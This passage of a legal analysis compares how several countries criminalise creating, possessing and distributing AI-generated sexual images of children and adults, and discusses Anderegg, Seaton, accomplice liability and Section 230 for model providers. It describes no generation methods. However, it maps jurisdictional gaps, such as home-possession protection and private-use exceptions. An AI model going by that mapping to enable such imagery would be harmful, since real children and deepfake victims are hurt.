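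In the adult part of the table, the highest maximum sentence for making one image is 14 times the lowest. Countries set maximum sentences on very different scales, and the maximums are a poor guide to both the sentences courts impose and the enforcement powers available. For example, Dutch prosecutors can order a communications provider to make illegal content inaccessible, but only for offences serious enough to allow detention before trial. Van Weel and Herbert confirm that Article 254ba qualifies, even though its maximum sentence for making an image is one year. Prosecutors rarely use the power because reporting the content to the platform under EU rules is often quicker.

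### Proposals that are not yet offences

Scotland and Northern Ireland were both moving towards the English model when Bailie wrote in August 2026. The Scottish government had consulted on making it an offence to create or request an intimate image. In Northern Ireland, the Department of Justice had consulted on making it an offence to create, request, share or threaten to share a sexual deepfake of an adult. The justice minister planned to add the offences to the Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill at its Consideration Stage, when members of the Assembly vote on amendments.

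The proposals in Northern Ireland concern only adults. The Protection of Children (Northern Ireland) Order 1978 already criminalises making indecent pseudo-photographs of people who are, or appear to be, under 18. A provider that waited for the new offences before adopting any refusal rule there would have no rule in the meantime against child material that is already illegal to make.

Denmark's government instead prepared changes to copyright law that would create new personality rights, giving people more control over AI imitations of their faces and voices. Such a right would help someone object to a fake, but it would not in itself make it a crime to create one privately. Danes were still debating whether copyright law was the right place for these rights, and whether they needed new rights at all.

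### Children who do not exist

For images of children, the main differences concern realism and whether a real child must be involved.

The Netherlands punishes making, possessing or gaining access to a sexual image in which a child is involved or "apparently" involved. The word "apparently" extends the offence to pictures of children who do not exist. The article does not specify how realistic the picture must be, so it is unclear from its text alone whether the offence covers an obvious cartoon.

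South Korea's statutory definition of child sexual exploitation material is broader. It includes "representations" that a viewer could clearly recognise as children or adolescents, as quoted in an August 2025 judgment (Supreme Court of Korea, 2025), and this wording could cover drawings and animation. Fulfilling the test request for a sexual drawing of an invented child could therefore be a creation offence in South Korea, whereas the English offence for such drawings applies only once someone possesses the drawing.

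German law depends much more on realism. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) explains that Germany punishes generating, possessing and distributing child sexual abuse material, but criminalizes only some acts involving artistic or cartoon-like pictures. The paper distinguishes photorealistic images, which imitate photographs, from realistic ones, which look lifelike but would not pass as photographs. German law generally treats the two alike. A lifelike digital painting can therefore be criminal under German law, though English prosecutors would probably treat it as a prohibited image rather than a pseudo-photograph.

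German law only partly covers cartoons. Under section 184b of the Criminal Code, the possession offence requires the content to show a real or realistic event, but the distribution offence does not. Someone who keeps an unrealistic drawing at home commits no possession offence, but posting the same drawing online can be a crime.

Japan's Supreme Court held in January 2020 that the country's 1999 child pornography law covers only depictions of children who exist. The court upheld the conviction of a defendant who had based computer graphics on photographs of real girls. Under that reading, the law can cover a computer-made picture of a real child but not a photorealistic picture of an invented one. A provider can rarely tell the two apart from the finished image. Japan's general obscenity law may still apply when someone distributes a picture that the child pornography law doesn't cover.

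Canada has the widest definition among these countries. Section 163.1 of its Criminal Code covers visual representations of a person shown as under 18, even if the child does not exist or the image does not look real. It also covers some audio recordings and writing. A text qualifies if it advocates sexual activity with a child, or if its dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of sexual activity with a child that would be an offence. A language model can therefore produce unlawful material by writing such a story.

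Canada also has an exception for private creation. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada heard the case of a man charged with possessing material that included his own writings. The court upheld most of the law but exempted written or visual material that the accused created alone, holds alone and keeps only for personal use. The exemption covers making such material as well as possessing it, since otherwise a person could lawfully keep a private diary but not write it.

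The judges had diaries and drawings in mind. It is unclear whether a user who prompts a model to make a picture has created it "alone". The requirement that the user alone hold the material is even harder to meet on a hosted service, because the provider's server also holds the file, at least briefly. Even if both conditions were met, the exception would protect the user's private expression without giving a company any right to produce the material for customers.

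In England and Wales, section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it a crime to possess instructions for abusing children, even if they contain no sexual story. Mai and colleagues explain that the offence extends to guides for making abuse images with AI. A text model therefore needs a rule about such instructions in England and Wales and a rule about sexual stories in Canada, because an image policy alone would cover neither.

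In the United States, the result for invented and drawn children depends on obscenity and on constitutional protection for speech.

### The revised EU directive

Directive 2011/93/EU sets minimum criminal law on child abuse material in the EU. Its definition includes realistic images of children who do not exist, but Article 5(8) lets each member state decide whether to punish someone who makes such an image solely for private use. States have this choice only if the maker used no pornographic material of real children and there is no risk of the image spreading.

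The negotiations over a replacement were partly about closing this kind of gap. In December 2024 the Council, which represents national governments, settled on a position that did not criminalise AI-generated abuse material. Euronews (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament, industry and campaigners pressed the Council to change its position. The Council and Parliament reached a provisional agreement on 22 June 2026. ECPAT International's *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead*, a statement by a network of organisations against child sexual exploitation, describes a new definition that clearly covers AI-generated content, "including when produced for personal use". If the final text matches that description, member states would lose at least some of their current freedom to leave private creation unpunished.

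The agreement also applies to some text. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) lists new offences of producing, possessing or disseminating instruction manuals for abuse. These resemble the English offence more than Canada's rules on stories. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026) adds that the directive will cover designing, adapting, distributing and supplying AI systems for making abuse material.

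The EU has not yet adopted the revision. BILL's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, an automated legislative tracker, reports that the responsible parliamentary committee approved it on 4 November 2026 and lists formal adoption by Parliament and the Council as pending. Member states will then have three years to change their criminal law, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse*. Until they do, existing national law decides whether a user who privately generates an image of an invented child commits a crime, and the answer can differ between member states.

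## When private possession is protected: the United States

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, and pictures count as speech. It does not generally protect obscene material, and it does not protect sexual images made with real children. But since 1969 the Supreme Court has protected people who keep obscene material at home. It has refused to protect people who keep sexual images made with real children. An AI-generated picture of an invented child can be obscene even though no child took part in making it. On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court decided which rule applies to such a picture.

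### From Stanley to section 1466A

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police found three reels of obscene film in a man's home, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court held the conviction unconstitutional, reasoning that a state may not dictate what people read or watch alone at home. The 2026 decision reprinted in full in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) cites later rulings that this right does not extend to buying obscene material, importing it for private use or carrying it across state lines.

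*Miller v. California* (1973) set the test for obscenity that courts still use. A work is obscene only if it meets all three conditions. An average person applying community standards must find that the work, as a whole, appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex. The work must show, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the law specifically defines. Finally, it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Community standards govern the first two conditions but not the third (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

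In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court treated sexual images of real children as a separate category. States may ban them whether or not they are obscene, because making them involves abusing a child and circulating them adds to the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban possessing them at home as well. The Court reasoned that Ohio was trying to protect victims and destroy the market for these images, whereas Georgia's law in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) had been meant to protect the viewer's mind.

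In 1996 Congress went further and banned images that appeared to show a minor, even if no minor existed and the image was not obscene. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck down that ban, holding that its decision in *Ferber* depended on the abuse of real children during production.

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which created section 1466A of the federal criminal code. The section covers obscene depictions of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, including drawings, cartoons and sculptures, even if the minor does not exist. Subsection (a) punishes producing, distributing or receiving such a depiction, or possessing it with intent to distribute, and subsection (b) punishes possession alone. The United States therefore has a federal creation offence that covers images of invented children and, unlike the English offence, extends to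 drawings. A Senate report that Hall and Carpenter quote assumed that realistic, wholly synthetic abuse images would remain "prohibitively expensive" for the foreseeable future.

### The case against Steven Anderegg

In October 2023 Meta, Instagram's parent company, reported that a user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images. The Justice Department said the recipient was a 15-year-old boy and that the user had told him how he made the images with Stable Diffusion. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer with a background in AI. The government alleges that Anderegg installed the model on his own laptop, added components that extended what it could depict, and generated hundreds of photorealistic sexual images of young children, according to the court's opinion in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026).

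Prosecutors brought four charges: producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to someone under 16, and possessing them. The opinion puts all four under section 1466A, although the Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) also cites section 1470, a separate offence of sending obscene material to a child. District Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge and, as The Independent reported, let the other three go forward. The government appealed before any trial, so no jury had decided whether Anderegg did these things or whether the images were obscene. The appeal judges had to assume the allegations were true. The government conceded that the images did not depict any actual child and could not be linked to one.

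A three-judge panel of the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal. The government had argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Section 1466A requires a link to interstate commerce. Prosecutors planned to prove that link by showing that the laptop had crossed state lines and that Anderegg had downloaded the model from the internet. The panel replied that the link gives Congress the power to legislate, but the charge still punished keeping images at home. The films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults. The panel disagreed because the 1969 decision depended on where the material was, regardless of what it showed.

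That left the question of whether synthetic abuse images are close enough to real ones for *Osborne* to apply. The government argued that offenders could use synthetic images to groom children, and that viewing them might make sex with children seem normal. It said a ban would shrink the market for images of real abuse. It also warned that, as synthetic and real images become indistinguishable, people who possess real images could escape conviction and police could waste time searching for children who do not exist.

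The panel held that the Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in 2002. The Court had required a much stronger and more direct connection between the images and child abuse than a tendency to encourage it, which ruled out the arguments about grooming and normalisation. It found the market argument implausible because few people would risk prison by abusing real children if computer images served as well. It answered the argument about the difficulty of proof by saying that "The Government may not suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech."

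The panel's use of that last passage is the most contestable step. In 2002 the Court was defending images that were not obscene, whereas section 1466A(b)(1) covers only obscene ones, as the government pointed out. The panel answered that the government had offered no new justification for the narrower statute and, in its brief, had largely repeated the 2002 claims about grooming. The judges looked at some of the research and found it inconclusive. In a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, 43.9% of people convicted of possession had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. But the Commission had reported in 2012 that most research did not show that viewing child pornography by itself causes sex offences. Stronger evidence could therefore change the result in a later case.

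Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, also wrote a concurrence, joined by Judge Kolar, that asked the Supreme Court for more guidance if a suitable case arises. Two justices had predicted in 2002 that technology might one day make laws against real abuse images impossible to enforce, and Lee noted that some experts think that day has come. He also made an argument that the government had not. Because some training data has contained abuse images, demand for synthetic images might increase demand for real ones as training material, which would bring back the market reasoning of *Osborne*. The case had too little evidence to test this argument, and developers who collected such images by accident did not create much of a market. The argument applies better to offenders who seek out recordings of abuse to train a LoRA.

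Others have also called on the Supreme Court to act. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the decision shows the need for clearer principles. PACT, a child-protection group, urges the justices to revisit their 2002 ruling in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2026). The ordinary 90-day period for petitioning the Supreme Court ended on 23 November 2026, but a justice can extend it and a timely request for rehearing restarts it. News coverage up to early December mentioned neither a rehearing nor a petition.

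### What remains a crime

The decision held section 1466A(b)(1) unconstitutional only as applied to Anderegg's possession at home, so the provision remains law. The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The table shows how little conduct the decision protects.

| Conduct | Image | Position under federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping it at home | Obscene, invented child | Protected in the Seventh Circuit |
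| Keeping it at home | Recorded abuse of a real child | Crime, which *Osborne* permits |
| Keeping it at home | Innocent photograph of an identifiable child, altered to look sexual | Crime; neither the 2002 nor the 2026 decision protects it |
| Keeping it elsewhere | Obscene, invented child | Crime; *Stanley* protects the home |
| Making it | Obscene, invented child | Crime; the appeal did not consider the charge |
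| Receiving or distributing it | Obscene, invented child | Crime |
| Sending it to a minor | Obscene, invented child | Crime |

The row on altered photographs matters most for nudification. In 2002 the Supreme Court noted that such pictures affect the interests of real children and are closer to the images in *Ferber*, and it left the ban on them in place. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, likewise says the First Amendment does not protect faked pornographic images of teenage girls, though it does protect some other synthetic material.

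Anderegg also challenged the production charge, claiming a right to produce obscene material privately at home as well as to possess it, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*. Peterson let the production charge stand, and the government's appeal concerned only possession. The argument for Anderegg is that someone who runs a model on a laptop makes and possesses the image at almost the same moment, so a right to possess it does little to protect that person if the state can punish making it. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted similar reasoning in *Sharpe* when it extended its private-use exception to making material.

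American precedent gives him less help. *Stanley* concerned "mere possession", and the Supreme Court later refused to extend it to a person who imports obscene material purely for private use, so a private purpose is not enough. The Seventh Circuit panel also pointed to the separate production charge in stressing how narrow its question was. A court could well uphold that charge, but no decision on this appeal settles the matter. Until one does, an American user who generates such an image at home risks prosecution for making it, even where keeping it is protected.

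### Seaton and the other courts

Ten months before *Anderegg*, another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, upheld a conviction under section 1466A for three anime images on a man's computer in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025). The court reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. It distinguished *Free Speech Coalition* because the 1996 law did not require images to be obscene, and it found that a reasonable jury could consider the three images obscene.

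The two decisions concern different acts, although they sound contradictory. The jury convicted Seaton of receiving the images, and *Stanley* gives nobody a right to receive obscene material. The Eighth Circuit's opinion does not mention *Stanley*, and because it is unpublished, it does not bind later panels of that court. In March 2026 Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that an obvious cartoon involving no child cannot be obscene. Their argument is about what the picture shows, so it does not rely on Anderegg's claim to privacy at home.

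A trial court's ruling conflicts with *Anderegg* more directly. The Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* reports that the court rejected an Ohio man's First Amendment challenge to charges of receiving and possessing obscene AI-generated images. A jury then convicted him. Someone who keeps such images at home therefore cannot assume that courts outside the Seventh Circuit will treat the possession as protected.

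### A user's immunity and a provider's duty

*Anderegg* gives some users a defence against prosecution, but it gives them no claim against a company that declines to make the picture, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. Even against the government, the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to have someone supply it.

The defence is also weakest for people who use hosted models. Anderegg allegedly ran an open-weight model on his own laptop, so no provider could refuse his prompts. A user in Wisconsin who prompts a hosted service receives the image over the internet, and receipt is the act for which the jury convicted Seaton. If the service keeps the image in an online gallery, it is doubtful that the user possesses it "at home". The company has no home privacy to invoke, and it would be helping to produce and deliver an image that section 1466A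 forbids people to knowingly produce or distribute.

A provider should not relax its refusals for users in Illinois, Indiana or Wisconsin, including its refusal of the test request for a sexual drawing of an invented child. If the drawing is obscene, making or receiving it is a federal crime, even if keeping it might be protected. If it is not obscene, it may be lawful, but obscenity is as hard to predict from a prompt as it is under section 62 in England. A provider that refuses all such drawings will refuse some lawful ones, which it is free to do.

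### When the state presses companies to refuse

That freedom assumes the company makes the choice, but officials sometimes ask for refusals. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes a coalition letter that pressed X to put safeguards on Grok and suspend users. If a regulator threatens a company until it refuses lawful requests, the government has arguably censored the user through the company. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of claim in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), when it stopped a Rhode Island commission from intimidating book distributors with talk of prosecution. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it confirmed that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

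The objection fails for most of the requests discussed here. Officials may demand that companies obey valid criminal laws, and the First Amendment does not protect supplying obscene images of children or fake sexual images of identifiable children. The user cannot rely on *Stanley* either, because pressure on a provider affects supply, not possession at home.

The objection is stronger when the demand extends to lawful material. If a state required models to refuse every sexual drawing of a youthful-looking character, obscene or not, the requirement would resemble the 1996 law, and the state would probably have to defend it against *Free Speech Coalition*. It might rely on the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which *Constitutional Law Leading Case* discusses. In that case the Court applied only intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding standard than it uses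 for most laws aimed at the content of speech, and upheld a requirement that websites with sexual content check visitors' ages. But adults can still see the material after passing an age check, whereas a mandatory refusal would deny it to everyone.

A user bringing such a challenge would also have to show that the government caused the refusal. That would be hard if the company had its own reasons, such as its risk of liability under section 1466A or a wish not to make sexual images of children at all. A company can protect itself by recording those reasons when it adopts the rule, and by keeping any official demand separate from them.

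## Working out who commits the offence

Several people usually contribute to one generated image. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a general-purpose image model. A second developer trains it further on nude photographs and republishes it. A company runs the modified version on its own servers as an app, and a customer uses the app to make an illegal picture. The picture would not exist without all four, but not all of them commit a crime.

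### Principals, accomplices and intent

The person who commits a crime is its principal. Someone who deliberately helps or encourages the principal is an accomplice, and courts can usually convict an accomplice of the same crime. Since all four people in the example contributed to the picture, their liability depends mostly on what each knew and wanted.

The customer who typed an explicit prompt plainly wanted the picture. Developers rarely want anyone to make CSAM, but they often know that somebody might. Under German law, a developer who foresees this possibility and accepts it has conditional intent, while one who foresees it but seriously trusts that it will not happen is only negligent. Germany's CSAM offences require intent, so a negligent developer commits no crime under them, but one with conditional intent may be an accomplice.

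### A German study of who is liable

In January 2026 Mojica-Hanke and colleagues published an analysis of how these rules apply to image models. They knew of no earlier study of providers' criminal liability. Two computer scientists wrote scenarios, which two prosecutors from Bavaria's central cybercrime office and two legal scholars analysed, each pair working separately. The pairs disagreed on some points at first but resolved them all in joint discussions. The paper gives only the agreed answers, so readers can't see where the prosecutors and scholars had disagreed.

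In the baseline scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and deliberately generates realistic CSAM with it. The study then changes one or more properties of this scenario at a time.

| Property | Baseline | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Original foundation model | Modified by further training |
| Stated purpose | General, with no mention of nudity | A specific purpose, or nudity mentioned |
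| Pictures | Realistic | Artistic |
| Publication | Standalone download | App or hosted service |
| Location | Germany | User or server abroad |
| Terms of use | No mention of CSAM | Explicit ban |
| Safeguards | State of the art | Outdated or none |
| Link to the provider after release | None | Reachable over the internet |
| Prompts and images | Provider has no access | Provider stores, shares or sells them |

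In the baseline, the user is the principal because the user starts the generation. Whoever is responsible for the model may be an accomplice for giving the user access to it, if prosecutors can prove intent. That person must be a human being, such as an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative, because German criminal law does not apply to companies. The authors say that liability falls on the representative, not the company's employees, but they also write that any contributor whose actions enabled the misuse may be liable. Engineers therefore should not assume they are immune.

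### The last person to modify the model

An original developer who also makes the modification remains responsible. If someone else makes it, the risk of accomplice liability shifts mainly to whoever modified the model last, because the original developer is further removed from the user's crime. In the example above, the developer who added the nude photographs faces more of this risk than the one who published the general model. The app company's contribution also counts, because it gave the customer access.

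A model's stated purpose matters mainly as evidence of intent. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues reach the same result for a model meant to illustrate furniture catalogues as for one meant to make advertisements with people in them. But if a developer advertises nudity, that can help prosecutors prove intent when other circumstances also point to misuse. Intent is clear for some LoRAs on the dark web, whose stated purpose is to make CSAM.

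Restricting a model to drawings does not remove the risk, because the developer cannot usually tell which users plan to disseminate them.

### Terms of use as evidence

Many providers ban CSAM in their terms of use. The ban is part of a contract between the user and the provider, and it does not protect the provider from prosecution. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that the ban can even help prosecutors, because it shows that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it.

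A provider's ban on CSAM is good evidence that it foresaw the risk, but not that it accepted it. A provider that enforces its ban with working safeguards can say that it tried to prevent misuse, but one without safeguards cannot. The authors think a provider's technical expertise can also show that it knew about possible misuse, so deleting the ban would not help much. The EU AI Act requires some providers to assess and monitor risks, and the authors also think that if a provider's assessment identifies CSAM as a risk and the provider does nothing, the assessment could become evidence of intent.

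### The moment of access

In the study, safeguards have the largest effect on the provider's criminal liability. If state-of-the-art safeguards reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates, an accomplice charge is unlikely. If the safeguards are outdated or missing, prosecutors may argue that the provider consciously accepted the risk. The paper does not quantify the tolerable risk, and what counts as "state of the art" will change each year.

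The date as of which a court assesses the safeguards therefore matters. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues choose the "moment of access", when the user gains technical access to the model. This is the download for a standalone model, but it recurs with every request to a hosted model, because the provider can still update the system.

Suppose a researcher publishes a model in 2026 with the best safeguards available and then forgets about it. A user downloads it in 2028, when much better safeguards are standard. On the study's reasoning, the researcher must meet the 2028 standard. That would mean updating the file or withdrawing it, and permanent research archives may allow neither, according to the study. A download made in 2026 is different, because the researcher cannot improve a copy that someone else already has. The study does not settle who is responsible if the 2028 user gets a stranger's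 copy after the researcher has withdrawn the original.

A company that hosts a model has to keep its refusals current for as long as the service is open. It may also have to report offenders, restrict their accounts or take preventive measures because of what it learns about its users. The paper still recommends hosting a model over offering it for download, because a host can act on what it learns. This recommendation is also relevant to release decisions, but criminal liability is only one consideration in them.

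### Storing, sharing and selling the output

A provider can become involved in further offences after the image is created, but storing a user's illegal images does not automatically make it liable. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues apply the EU's Digital Services Act, which protects a host that has no actual knowledge of illegal content and acts without delay once it learns of it. Applying the Act here is open to argument because the protection covers information "provided by" a user, and a prosecutor could reply that the company's own model produced the image.

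If the provider knows users are sharing CSAM through its service and allows it, the user's main offence may be dissemination, with the provider as an accomplice. A provider that sells users' prompts and images, knowing they include CSAM, takes a greater risk because it could itself be a principal in distributing them. A public gallery or a data-licensing deal can therefore expose a company to more serious charges than the generator does.

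### How likely a prosecution is

The study interprets statutes, and no German court has yet applied its reasoning to a provider. The authors say a conviction would require a prosecutor who regards the provider's conduct as aiding the crime and judges who agree. They knew of no pending criminal case against a provider anywhere. That soon changed in France, where police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026 in an investigation that covered sexualised images made by Grok (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk*, 2026). The head of the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section has since called for Elon Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, *Elon Musk*, 2026).

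Germany has prosecuted an internet executive on similar reasoning before. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had reached CSAM through its internet service. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues say providers lacked legal certainty until legislation in 2007.

German case law on everyday services also favours providers. The Federal Court of Justice does not normally treat someone who supplies an ordinary service as an accomplice if they merely think it possible that a customer will use it for a crime. The exception is a supplier who recognises a very high risk of this and in effect chooses to support a customer evidently inclined to offend. The developer of a general image model could rely on this rule even if the model's safeguards were imperfect, but it would be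 harder for the developer of a LoRA trained on nude photographs of teenagers to do so.

### Whether an English provider makes the image

English prosecutors have treated the user of an AI tool as the maker of the images. The Crown Prosecution Service did so in the case of Hugh Nelson, who used AI tools to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images. It is less clear whether the company running the model is also a maker.

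The broad reading of "making" under the 1978 Act comes from cases about downloads. In *R v Bowden* (1999) the Court of Appeal gave the word its dictionary meaning, "to cause to exist; to produce by action, to bring about". In *Regina v Graham Westgarth Smith, Mike Jayson* (2002) the court applied this meaning to an image that stays on a user's screen for only a second. The trial judge in Jayson's case had described him as selecting pages and so converting electronic information into a picture. A user who writes a prompt does something close to this. But a company whose server computes the picture also causes it to exist, and these cases don't limit an image to one maker.

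The mental element is harder to prove against a company. The 2002 judgment requires a deliberate act by someone who knows that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. A person who opens an unsolicited email attachment with no idea what it contains is not guilty. Smith's conviction stood because his messages with the sender allowed a jury to find that he knew what he would be sent. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), judges had already held that a man did not "make" copies his browser stored automatically without his knowledge.

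A hosted service also produces images automatically, and usually nobody at the company knows about any particular one. Unlike Atkins, though, the company set up the machine and may know that some customers ask for CSAM. This general knowledge probably does not meet the test in the 2002 judgment, which concerns the particular image being made. If one image in a million is illegal, no given image is "likely" to be. The company's position is much worse if a manager learns that a particular account or feature keeps producing such images and does not stop it.

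Section 66E, the offence covering adults, requires that a person "intentionally creates" the image. When a customer asks a general-purpose model to undress a colleague, nobody at the company knows of her or has decided to make the picture, so the customer is the more natural principal and the model is the customer's tool. That argument is weaker for an app whose only function is to undress people in photographs, because a prosecutor could argue that its managers intended every picture it made, whoever it showed.

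If the company is not a principal, it could still be an accomplice. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *R v Jogee* (2016), English law has required an accomplice to intend to assist or encourage the crime. Foreseeing the crime is evidence of that intention but is not enough on its own. A developer who foresees misuse and accepts it could therefore have conditional intent under German law but lack the intent that English law requires of an accomplice.

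The Serious Crime Act 2007 partly closes this gap by making it a separate offence to do something capable of assisting an offence, believing that the offence will be committed and that the act will assist it. The assisted offence need not take place, and a defendant who acted reasonably has a defence. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 excludes the offence of requesting an intimate image from this rule, but not the offence of creating one. A provider that keeps a feature running in the belief that customers will use it to make fake nudes without consent could be at risk of liability, although a court would have to decide how specific that belief must be. Parliament has also created offences aimed at the tools themselves, which have their own rules on intent.

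### When a manager's crime becomes the company's

English courts can convict a company, but prosecutors have often struggled to find a person senior enough to count as its "directing mind". Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives them another way to prove the company's guilt. Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that, since 29 June 2026, an organisation commits any UK offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within the scope of their authority. An earlier version of the rule covered only specified economic crimes.

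A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how the organisation's activities should be managed, or in managing them, according to Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) points out that job titles do not determine who is a senior manager. The head of an image product or of a safety team may therefore qualify. A briefing on Mondaq adds that prosecutors need not show that the organisation authorised the crime or knew about it. The rule also applies to some non-UK companies, according to O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

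Section 250 still requires a senior manager to have committed an offence. If customers make illegal images and no senior manager had the necessary intent, knowledge or belief, the section does not make the company guilty. Prosecutors cannot combine what several managers knew, because one manager must have committed the whole offence.

Suppose the head of an app reads weekly reports showing that customers mostly use one feature to undress photographs of people they know. She keeps the feature because it sells subscriptions. A court might find that she intended to assist those customers, or that she believed their offences would follow. The company would then be guilty as well. Its written refusal policy would not protect it, because section 250 has no "reasonable procedures" defence, as Hargreaves (2026) notes in *Section 250*. Compliance work, such as switching the feature off or paying for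 filters that worked, would have protected the company because prosecutors would then struggle to prove her intent.

On the same facts in Germany, prosecutors could charge only the manager.

### Accomplices in the United States

US federal law punishes as a principal anyone who aids or abets a federal crime. Under *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the accomplice must take some step to further the crime and intend to make it happen. The Supreme Court applied the same principles in a civil case, *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had accused gun manufacturers of aiding illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers while knowing that some of them, whom the complaint did not identify, sold to traffickers. The Court held that this did not amount to aiding and abetting.

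The provider of a general image model is in a similar position if it knows only that some unknown customers will misuse the model. It has less protection if it continues to serve a particular account that it knows is generating CSAM. FIRE, an American free-speech group, likewise says that operators who knowingly give substantial assistance to people making such material may face liability. A federal court can also convict a company for a crime that any employee, however junior, committed within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

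Providers may argue that they knew nothing because software handled every request. A California federal judge rejected a version of that argument in March 2026 in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, a civil case about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. Meta said that no human had noticed the fraud because its review of the advertisements was automated. The judge said that Meta had chosen to use software and so could not claim ignorance. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, criticises the judge for not addressing the hard question of when a machine "knows" something. A criminal court would have to address that question if a provider's filter flagged an image as probable CSAM and the system delivered it anyway.

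### Whether Section 230 protects a model's output

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user uploads a fake nude to a social network, the section generally protects the network from lawsuits over it. A service loses this protection if it is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the content.

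Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so it cannot stop a prosecution under section 1466A. It can block civil claims and state criminal charges. If it covered a model's output, Florida and Texas could still prosecute users under their creation offences but would struggle to prosecute the provider.

The argument for immunity under Section 230 is that the user supplies the idea and the developer never created the specific result, according to American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI*. Opponents reply that the model composes something new. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, says it does not protect chatbots for what they generate, according to Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass*. His view does not bind a court, but some companies seem to share his doubts. Character.AI, a chatbot company, did not raise Section 230 when it was sued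 over its product, a lawyer told Fortune (2025).

*Bouck* supports the opponents. The plaintiffs alleged that scammers gave Meta's advertising tool a message and the tool produced new text and images, including some of the false statements that deceived the plaintiffs. The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced this language without the scammers, but held that the language was still Meta's creation and refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, decided the same day, he applied Section 230 and dismissed a similar claim because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements the scammers wrote.

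On that reasoning, the result for nudification depends on which part of the picture is unlawful. The user supplies an ordinary photograph and the model adds the naked body, which makes the image illegal. A company that generates the image and also hosts it on a social network could lose immunity for generating it but keep immunity for hosting it. The case is closer when a user uploads a finished fake and asks only for a small change in brightness, because the unlawful content was already there.

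*Bouck* is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations, and other trial courts have considered different uses of AI. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a court held that a website kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate content, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. But courts are becoming more reluctant to dismiss claims about generated content early, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). A provider should therefore not count on this immunity.

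Losing the immunity does not make a company liable, because the plaintiff must still prove a claim. The *Bouck* plaintiffs had earlier succeeded by arguing that Meta helped create the false statements, but that argument in effect made theirs a securities fraud case. They lost in June 2026 because federal law barred them from bringing such a case under state law.

Companies also argue that users are to blame, and xAI has even sued one over images made with Grok (Techdirt, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, 2026). Jess Miers, a technology lawyer, told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. This is a sensible argument about fault, but it fits poorly with Section 230, which depends on who developed the content, not on how careful they were. Good refusals help a provider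 more against claims that it was negligent or knew what its users were doing.

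## Meeting the laws aimed at the tool itself

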